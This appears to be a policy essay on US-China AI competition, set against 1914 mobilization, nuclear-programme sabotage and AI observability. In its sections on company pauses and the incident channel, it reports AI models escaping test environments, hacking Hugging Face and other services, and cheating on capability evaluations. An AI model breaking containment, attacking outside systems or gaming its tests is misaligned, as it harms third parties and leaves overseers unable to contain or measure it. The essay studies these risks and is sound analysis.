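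China's shortage is in chips, and above all in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of that memory should rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. Multiplying the two gaps gives Huawei roughly half a per cent of Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026 and one per cent in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's output.

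Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training their models on Western chips whenever they can get them.

American rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but don't stop those companies from using such chips remotely in other countries. Washington could also relax the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

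An export decision of that size is one of the few ways a government could shift the balance of compute on a particular day, although China would still need time to receive the chips and build data centers to house them. It also differs from an ordinary mobilization because the United States would be strengthening its rival.

All of this describes only the sites in Epoch's database, which covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Most of those sites are American. China may have data centres that the database misses, but they would not make up for a chip shortage on this scale unless China had also obtained the chips in secret.

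### Who decides to stop

American AI companies decide for themselves when to train a model, whereas in 1914 a head of state signed the order to mobilize and a general staff carried it out. In the second half of 2026, the two best-known companies decided several times to stop or wait.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI says it immediately paused use of its most advanced models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. It also stopped some training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) specifies that this was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued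 throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused again. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some of the agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

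The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

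On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to guard its model weights better and improve its models' alignment (how well their behaviour fits human values), and was not responding to any incident. It moved more than 100 technical employees to this work from work on more capable models.

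Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly, but the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

These decisions look very unlike those of July 1914. Russia's generals had no workable plan for partial mobilization, whereas OpenAI stopped some kinds of work and continued others. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks, though no emergency forced it to. On the recent trend, frontier training compute would grow by about 20 per cent in that time.

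But the pauses are weaker evidence of restraint between countries. Both companies are American, and their most serious competitors are other American companies. Neither was conceding anything to an enemy it expected to fight. Both pauses were also short, and each company decided what its pause covered. Chinese firms might behave the same way, but none of these cases involves one.

A pause in AI training is easy to both start and end. Reservists who have gone home need days to return to their units, but a company can restart a training run as soon as its managers agree. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended its pause on 1 October, so for three weeks an outsider relying on its announcements would have thought the pause was still on. A government that wanted to calm a rival by having its companies stop training would need a way to show that they had not quietly started again.

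The American government did not order any of these pauses. Several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, have signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. Amodei wants more, including mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organizations. For now, a Chinese official who wanted to know whether the next large American training run would start on time would need to learn the plans of a few companies, and the White House might not know them.

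### Looking for a mobilization order

Even a slow buildup could include a sudden step that changes the situation as the Russian order of 30 July 1914 did. Here is how five possible steps in an AI programme compare with that order:

| Step | Dated? | Visible to a rival? | Hard to reverse? | Quickly decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian general mobilization, 1914 | Yes | Within a day | Yes | Many leaders thought so |
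| Starting a very large training run | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Taking chips from customers for research | Yes | Partly | No | Probably not |
| Handing research to AI agents | Mostly not | Barely | Not so far | Possibly |
| Government takeover of laboratories | Yes | Probably | Fairly | No |
| Dispersing or hardening sites | Rarely | Buildings yes, copied files no | Buildings yes | No |

A training run has a planned start date, as Anthropic's move from November to January shows, but it takes weeks or months, and the company must then test and deploy the model. The company can stop at any point and lose only time and money. A rival who hears that a run has begun therefore has much longer to respond than Germany had. The start of a run might become more alarming if both governments believed that the model would begin an intelligence explosion, but they would be reacting to a forecast of what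 the run would produce.

Taking chips away from customers would be the closest equivalent to calling up reservists. The chips do civilian work in normal times, and a company or a government could reassign many of them to training or research. As with reservists, this would cost money for as long as it lasted, because the chips would stop earning revenue.

Suppose a company uses a quarter of its chips for training and research. If it moved the rest to that work, it would have four times as much compute for it. On the recent trend, training compute takes about ten months to grow that much, so the company would jump about ten months ahead. That is a large step, but customers would notice at once, and a rival could respond by doing the same with its own chips. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the chips are spread across many sites and a single training run works best on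 chips that are close together.

A US government takeover of the AI laboratories would happen on an identifiable date, because it would need a law or an order, and it would be hard to keep secret because thousands of people work for the companies. It would mainly affect beliefs, since it would not produce any new chips. Like Russia's partial mobilization in 1914, it might convince the other side that the threat was serious, because Beijing would conclude that Washington had stopped treating AI as a business. It would also give the decision to pause to officials who might see every pause as an advantage for China.

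Spreading out and hardening data centres could also alarm a rival, because a government that expected an attack would want to do both. Building the new sites takes as long as building any other data centre, but a company can copy its model weights to another site much more quickly, and nobody outside would see it.

Companies already take protective measures for ordinary reasons, so these measures are poor evidence of war plans. Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights from theft, and OpenAI has cut off its research models from the internet to contain them. A foreign intelligence service could mistake either step for preparation for a conflict. Once complete, these protections should make a crisis calmer, for the reasons Schelling gave for forces that can survive an attack. Until then, the work may tempt a rival to act before the targets become harder to hit.

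Handing research to AI agents could be the most important step, because it could lead to the sudden jump in power that makes prevention tempting in theory. It is also the hardest step to assign a date to, since a laboratory can hand over one task at a time for years. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research future ones, as part of an effort to prevent AI from building its successors without human intervention. This gives each of its new models a first day on which it may do research, though outsiders may never learn when that day is.

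So far, a company can take research work back from its AI systems. When OpenAI paused in September, it stopped training and stopped using its most advanced models internally, so its researchers worked without them for 11 days. Taking the work back might become much harder if a laboratory depended on AI systems for research that its staff could no longer follow.

### When AI does the research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This rise is the best available sign that the buildup may not stay gradual, but the estimates come from one company and rely on ratings by its own models. Anthropic also reported in a September system card, a document that accompanies a new model, that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

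The two findings are compatible. Imagine a research project that consists of 100 days of work, each day's work depending on the last. If AI takes over 26 of those days and finishes its part instantly, people still need 74 days for the rest, so the project goes only 35 per cent faster. In general, if AI instantly does a share *s* of the work, the project goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast:

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of the whole project |
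|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The real gain at 26 per cent is probably lower, because AI takes some time to do its part and people spend time checking it. It could also be higher, since AI agents can run experiments that the staff would never have run. But under the formula, a steady rise in AI's share could produce little acceleration for a long time and then a great deal. Raising the share from zero to 50 per cent doubles the speed, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the speed by ten.

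Claude's share rose by about 4 percentage points a month between February and August. At that rate it would pass 50 per cent in early 2027 and 90 per cent towards the end of that year, but two measurements six months apart are a poor basis for a forecast. The last tasks to hand over may also be the hardest, such as choosing which problems to work on. If AI never takes over those tasks, the speed levels off, however quickly AI does everything else.

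Chips are another limit. AI researchers need to run experiments, which compete with training and customers for the same data centres. Even if the researchers worked ten times faster, new electricity connections would not arrive ten times sooner. These limits would hold back an intelligence explosion that depended on much more hardware, but would have less effect on one that came from better algorithms, because a company could make its models far more capable on the chips it already has.

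## What a rival can see

Foreign governments can count the physical parts of an AI programme fairly well, but they know much less about what a company does with its chips. A better algorithm needs no new building, so a government could photograph every data centre in a rival country and still miss it. Even the companies often have trouble measuring how capable their models are.

| Part of the programme | How a rival can observe it | How reliable the result is |
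|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power supply | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Good for large sites |
| Chips | Sales records, estimates of factory output | Good for legal sales, poor for smuggling |
| Published models | Using them or downloading them | Good, but shows only a minimum |
| Algorithms | Research papers, departing staff, spying | Patchy |
| Unreleased models | Announcements, leaks, spying | Poor |
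| Use of AI inside laboratories | Announcements, leaks, spying | Poor |
| Intent | Public statements, spying, guesses from everything above | Poor |

### Buildings, power and chips

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, which makes the large ones hard to hide. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the heat also makes them hard to put underground. The cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, so an analyst can count the units in a satellite image and estimate how much power the building uses.

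Epoch AI's public estimates of power are usually off by no more than a factor of 1.4, or about five months of growth at the recent pace. Intelligence agencies presumably do better, because they also have sharper images, intercepted messages and spies.

A site's electrical power is an uncertain guide to its computing capacity if the analyst doesn't know which chips it holds. For example, an analyst who assumed that Huawei's site at Horinger held American chips would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

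The United States has let Nvidia sell some of its H200 chips to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so American officials should know from sales records roughly how many China has bought. They know less about smuggled chips and have to estimate how many China makes for itself. Hendrycks and Khoja want to add location verification, in which a chip reports roughly where it is, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

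New American rules may remove one source of information. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad leaves records with their foreign owner. If it has to use chips in China instead, Washington can no longer ask a foreign owner for those records.

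China can probably monitor American AI development more easily than the United States can monitor China's. American companies publish their spending every quarter, and local newspapers report on their building sites. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would leave Chinese analysts fewer places to look.

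*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, suggests that governments track "compute mobilization latency", the time between a government's decision to use a country's computing power for a national purpose and the moment that power is available. The equivalent before 1914 was the time an army needed to mobilize. General staffs knew this for their own armies and had good estimates for their neighbours'. The paper does not estimate compute mobilization latency for any country. A rival would find it hard to estimate because it depends on contracts, software and emergency powers as much as on the number of chips.

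### Software and plans

A company's public models show only the minimum of what it can do. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model had produced OpenAI's claimed solution, announced in September, to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Before September, a foreign analyst who judged OpenAI by its public models would have underestimated its ability in mathematics, and OpenAI chose when to correct that impression.

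Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside". They work for one of the companies a rival would most want to watch, so they know how much of a laboratory's work can be kept secret.

Companies are also slow to disclose accidents and other developments. Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. OpenAI took three weeks to announce that its autumn training pause had ended. Both companies had ordinary reasons to investigate or fix things before speaking, but a foreign government would meanwhile have been relying on outdated information without knowing it.

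Outsiders know even less about how laboratories use their own models. They know that Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August only because Anthropic published the figure. No Chinese laboratory has to publish a comparable figure, and Anthropic could stop publishing its own.

### Companies struggle to measure their own models

Even someone with full access to a model may not be able to tell how capable it is. The evaluator METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from 11 hours to more than 270.

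The estimates differed because the model sometimes cheated, and testers can count those runs in different ways. The horizon is shortest if they count as failures, longest if they count as successes, and in between if they are left out. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks are too short to measure horizons that long.

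The longest estimate is about 25 times the shortest, which is between four and five doublings. Anthropic says time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the choice of how to score cheating shifts the estimate for the same model by about a year and a half of progress. A government trying to tell whether its rival was six months ahead or six months behind could get either answer from the same test results.

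Another test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar computer games and leaves it to work out the rules. People can solve all of these games. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores, each with a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task and manages what it remembers. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own memory features.

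Both scores are correct. The lower one is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment. The higher one is closer to what OpenAI's own staff could achieve, which is what a rival government would want to know. An intelligence service that tested the model with its own software might well get a score close to the lower one.

A model's measured ability also depends partly on how much computing time the tester allows. Pruet and colleagues point out that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly and succeed when it reasons for longer.

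All this makes a test score a poor trigger for sabotage. In 1914, by contrast, German officials needed less than a day to establish that Russia had ordered general mobilization, and no one in Berlin or St Petersburg disagreed about what the order was.

### Can a threat of sabotage work without good intelligence?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state is supposed to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance and leave its ordinary AI work alone. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither the United States nor China can see well enough to do this. In his example of a false alarm, the United States discovers that China is stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is racing ahead, and prepares to sabotage China's AI work, when China is actually about to launch a national cloud computing service. In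 the opposite mistake, American spies miss a powerful new model design and the United States acts too late.

Arnold thinks governments would rely too much on counting chips and data centres, when better algorithms or better use of data could matter just as much. Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency has understood them. Foreign agencies would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing advanced models, some of them at several sites. A spy with enough access to monitor a rival's progress could also steal it, and the rival has good reason to feed that spy false information.

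Arnold fears that this uncertainty could produce a spiral. If each side thinks the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each may want to attack first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear again, but it seems weaker here than Arnold suggests, because destroying a rival's data centres would do little to stop its hackers or missiles from reaching one's own. Fear of the rival's breakthrough is a better reason to attack than fear of its sabotage.

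Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that the danger Arnold describes exists in any race for superintelligence. States would see as little of each other's projects and be as afraid if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think MAIM would help by encouraging governments to discuss which projects they find intolerable, agree on ways to check for them, and try mild responses before severe ones. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse.

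They also think governments would have time to notice the most dangerous step. They say most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. If that proved too optimistic, states could agree on an earlier limit. A limit doesn't need to be exact, either. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be before it used force, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

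The reply is convincing on where the danger comes from, but it doesn't show that a threat of sabotage will work when intelligence is poor. Let *d* be the chance that a state suffers sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance, *f* the chance that it suffers sabotage if it doesn't, and *L* what it loses when that happens. It expects to lose *dL* if it makes the bid and *fL* if it holds back. The threat therefore makes a bid less attractive by only

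(*d* − *f*)*L*.

In the earlier example of intelligence alarms, 90 per cent of real bids and 20 per cent of harmless programmes set off an attack, so the threat is worth 0.7*L*. If worse intelligence changed those figures to 60 and 40 per cent, the threat would be worth 0.2*L*. At 50 per cent for both, it would be worth nothing, because rivals would still sabotage programmes but a state would be no safer for holding back.

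Hendrycks and Khoja rely partly on weak security at the laboratories, which lets capable governments see inside. Anthropic and OpenAI are both tightening their security, and if they succeed, foreign governments will see less.

They would also treat a state as having confirmed its "belligerent intentions" if it protects its AI projects and refuses transparency despite mild sabotage and offers of talks. That inference is risky because a company may refuse inspectors to keep its methods from competitors, and it may tighten security because its own models keep escaping.

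### Kreps on the ambiguous years

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues, that the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states cannot tell how capable their rivals are, what those rivals intend or what they would fight over. States therefore assume the worst and may decide to strike while they can. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

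Kreps concludes that faster development could be safer if governments can follow it through published evaluations, estimates of computing power and similar signs. She suggests that outsiders could verify some of this from sites' electricity use and audits of their hardware. AGI might then calm crises by helping leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a move.

Shortening the dangerous period by developing AGI four times as fast is safer only if each year becomes less than four times as dangerous. Suppose the chance of a mistaken attack is 1 per cent a year. The total risk is then about 18 per cent over 20 years and about 5 per cent over five. But if racing raised the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the total over five years would again be about 18 per cent.

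Powell's theory gives a reason to expect each year of a faster race to be more dangerous, because the same shift in power happens in fewer years. Kreps is concerned with what states do not know about the present, whereas in Powell's theory states may fight even when they know exactly what is coming.

The early Cold War gives her only partial support. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed American officials that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared. A year later, photographs from a spy plane revealed Soviet missiles in Cuba and started the worst crisis of the period. Better information calmed the Americans when the news was good. The years that followed were calmer partly because both sides were building missile forces that could survive an attack.

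Kreps's timetable may already be out of date. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short without anyone deciding to speed it up. Her proposal would still lack the transparency she assumes, and a faster race gives companies more reason to keep their methods secret.

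### Are civilian and military AI too alike to verify?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that even two willing governments could check an agreement on AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look nearly identical and both are spread through the whole economy. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the code, the training data and the way the army used the system. No government would allow this, because the inspector would learn its weaknesses and its companies' secrets.

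They contrast this with nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit a reactor without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. Nuclear power is also a small, separate industry, whereas the same AI model might plan deliveries for both a supermarket and an army.

Vaynman and Volpe are most convincing about limits on what AI is used for. A ban on military models would be almost impossible to check. Inspectors could more easily check a limit on size, such as a cap on chips per site or compute per training run, because they could count hardware and record its use without knowing what the model was for.

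Such a limit, however, would protect less over time if algorithms keep improving, because the compute that trains a harmless model this year could train a dangerous one in a few years. Governments could verify compliance and still fear what the other side was doing within the limit. They would have to lower it repeatedly, and the country with the better algorithms would lose less each time.

Their own proposal is that leading states and companies agree on visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as separate hardware or built-in markers. The proposal has a good precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s both had put their missiles in underground silos and left their space rockets above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart. The two countries made these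 choices for practical reasons, but they also helped arms control.

A similar division for AI might put computers that serve customers and computers for research in separate buildings. Foreign analysts could then watch the research sites and worry less about the rest. But companies save money by moving chips between the two uses as demand changes, and a government that wanted to cheat could do research in a building meant for serving customers.

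Vaynman and Volpe assume that major breakthroughs will be fairly visible, because companies want to sell what they invent. OpenAI's mathematics model gives this some support, since the company had a commercial reason to announce its results and did so. But it did not have to announce them promptly, and a company that planned to use a breakthrough for its own research would have a reason to say nothing.

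### Not seeing, and seeing without believing

In 1973 Israel's analysts saw the Egyptian and Syrian troops but explained them away. Arnold worries mostly about the other failure, in which the evidence never reaches the analyst. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies had spent on comparable models. It shocked financial markets, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it shocked them too.

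DeepSeek had hidden very little, however. It had released a preview of the model in November 2024 and published a technical report on the underlying model in December. American officials could have examined both, but few took them seriously enough. The surprise was therefore more like the one in 1973 than the result of successful secrecy.

A rival also seems more likely to misread anything that needs a large data centre. Nearly every large data centre so far has had an ordinary commercial explanation, so an analyst who assumes the next one does too will usually be right. Israeli analysts had the same experience with Egypt's regular exercises. AI executives constantly promise breakthroughs, much as Sadat kept promising war. Mueller points out that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, because they need investors. A Chinese analyst who ignored most of these claims would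 have a good record until one of them was true.

A new algorithm that runs on existing chips is the main exception. It might leave no evidence for anyone to misread, at least until the company used it to build something visible. This is also the kind of progress most likely to produce a sudden jump.

Hidden progress could make a rival calmer or more afraid. Egypt's secrecy in 1973 kept Israel calm because Israel already believed that Egypt would not fight. Before 2003, the United States already suspected Iraq of building weapons, so Iraq's secrecy alarmed it, and it read each gap in the evidence as concealment even though Iraq had little to hide.

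Every government knows that AI companies have unreleased models, so some suspicion is permanent. In normal times this is probably harmless, because a secret advance gives a rival no particular day on which to act. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. The danger would come in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan. Officials who had lived with uncertainty for years might then plan for the worst possibility.

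A worst-case guess can be far from the truth. Suppose a company's best unreleased model is usually three months ahead of its public one but has occasionally been a year ahead. If time horizons double every four months, the unreleased model's horizon is usually about 1.7 times as long as the public model's, but has occasionally been eight times as long. A cautious government would plan for eight, and its rival could not easily prove that the real figure was 1.7.

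Clear information is not always calming either. Pruet and colleagues note that a government with excellent information about its rival may become confident of winning a war. It may also find a weakness and decide to exploit it.

### The US-China channel

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but the American text has "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese text has "AI", because Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence. This could cause confusion, because strategists use "superintelligence" for AI that does not yet exist and whose development a state might attack to prevent.

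The US-China channel for AI incidents was still a plan in November. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would let either side warn the other quickly about a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes him as also expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

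Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he gave no details. Bessent later said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

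The channel could help most if an accident looked like an attack. OpenAI's agents have already broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington would convince Beijing that a similar break-in at a sensitive Chinese site was not deliberate. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who would answer the call on each side.

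A quick call is useful only if the caller knows what happened. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been Chinese, American officials could have spent nine days sincerely denying that an American company was involved. Beijing might then have doubted the correction.

Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, written in October, that the American and Chinese governments would each have to collect information about AI safety incidents and dangerous capabilities before they could share it. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report either to the government, nor does the voluntary accord that several of them signed in September. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared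 with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides the supervision of AI among several ministries and agencies, and no single body has the necessary expertise.

Even a perfect channel would solve little of the observability problem, because it would carry reports of accidents, while the fear behind MAIM is about programmes that are going well. A government close to a breakthrough would have no duty to report it and good reason not to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

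Exchanging testing methods may be more useful than the hotline. If both governments used the same test harness and the same rule for scoring cheating, their officials would get the same result when testing a published model, though they would still have to guess about unpublished ones.

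## Attacks on programmes and infrastructure: what they achieved

No government has openly attacked another country's AI programme to slow it down. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which aimed to delay a rival's technology. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Persian Gulf in 2026 had a different aim, but they are the best evidence of what explosives do to a large data centre.

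### Osirak, 1981

Iraq ordered the Osirak reactor from France in 1975. It had wanted a type that produces plutonium efficiently, but France would sell it only a research reactor that does not. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* describes how Israel first tried sabotage. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory, damaging the reactor cores awaiting shipment to Iraq. Israeli agents may also have murdered engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme.

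On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had started up. The raid lasted less than two minutes, and Israel lost no one. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later said the attack delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years. Reiter thinks it caused no substantial delay, because the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium it could produce ranged from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA's) to 8 (Israel's), and even a sophisticated bomb needs 5 kilograms. Making that much in secret would have been nearly impossible, because workers would have had to move heavy radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times with French technicians on site. The reactor would also have used far more fuel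 than normal, and France could have stopped supplying it.

After Israel's raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq let international inspectors confirm that Osirak had been destroyed while it built new facilities they did not know about. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their factories, and to build them with walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing for quick repairs.

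Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced the Iraqis onto a harder and slower technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. Ten years later they were on the threshold of a bomb anyway. Reiter dates the weapons effort earlier, to an order Saddam gave in December 1979. The account of that order comes from the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several people familiar with the programme have accused of exaggerating.

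Defenders of the raid, such as Jeremy Tamsett, answer that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. But Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one by 1993 or 1994, and the Iraqis had not finished designing the bomb, a problem they would have had with or without Osirak. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by a few years, but it was the 1991 war and the inspections that followed that ended the programme.

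### Stuxnet

Most experts attribute Stuxnet, a computer worm, to the United States and Israel. It got into the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and made centrifuges spin too fast until they broke.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noticed that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of that model often broke, but not usually in such numbers. Natanz had about 9,000 of them, according to Dawn's report on the same experts' follow-up study. The experts called Stuxnet's effect significant but found that Iran had kept stockpiling enriched uranium.

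American officials claimed that Stuxnet had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, according to the journal article *Stuxnet*. The broken centrifuges alone don't account for so long a delay. Losing 1,000 of 9,000 reduces output by about 11 per cent, so if Iran took six months to replace them, it lost less than three weeks' production. The rest of the delay would have to come from indirect effects, such as engineers stopping work to look for the fault.

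Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence that the Stuxnet worm had any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thinks it may even have benefited Iran. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so this doesn't prove that the worm failed, but any delay was clearly temporary.

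The worm was hard to detect because centrifuges often broke anyway, which is also why nobody can say how well it worked. Covert sabotage of an AI training run would be hard to detect and hard to assess for the same reason, since training runs also crash on their own. It would be a poor deterrent, because a company that blames its own engineers for a failed run does not learn that anyone is threatening it.

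### Iran, June 2025

In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. President Trump said the programme was "completely and fully obliterated". Official estimates over the next ten days disagreed widely. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported the Defense Intelligence Agency's early assessment from two people familiar with it, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects the others:

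| Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early assessment | A delay of a few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, 25 June | A delay of "many years" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 29 June | Enrichment could resume in a "matter of months" |
| Pentagon, 2 July | A delay of "one to two years" |

The Defense Intelligence Agency belongs to the Pentagon, which gave a much longer figure about a week later.

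Officials disagreed partly because they were estimating different things. Grossi meant how long Iran would need to get "a few cascades of centrifuges spinning", as quoted by Iran International. The Israeli commission meant how long Iran would need to become able to build nuclear weapons, which takes more work. Once Iran had weapons-grade uranium, it would probably need months to build a crude device and a year or more to build a missile warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*.

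How much Iran has to rebuild also depends on what survived. The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran's nuclear program back by months* (2025) reports an early American assessment that the strikes had not destroyed Iran's stocks of enriched uranium and had left some centrifuges intact. After the first Israeli strikes, Iran had told the IAEA it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was worried about where the uranium had gone. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* treats the fate of the stockpile and the underground sites as the main unknowns.

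These strikes were preventive. Iran had been on the threshold of a bomb for more than a year, but the Arms Control Association notes that the United States, Israel and the IAEA had presented no evidence that Iran had decided to build one.

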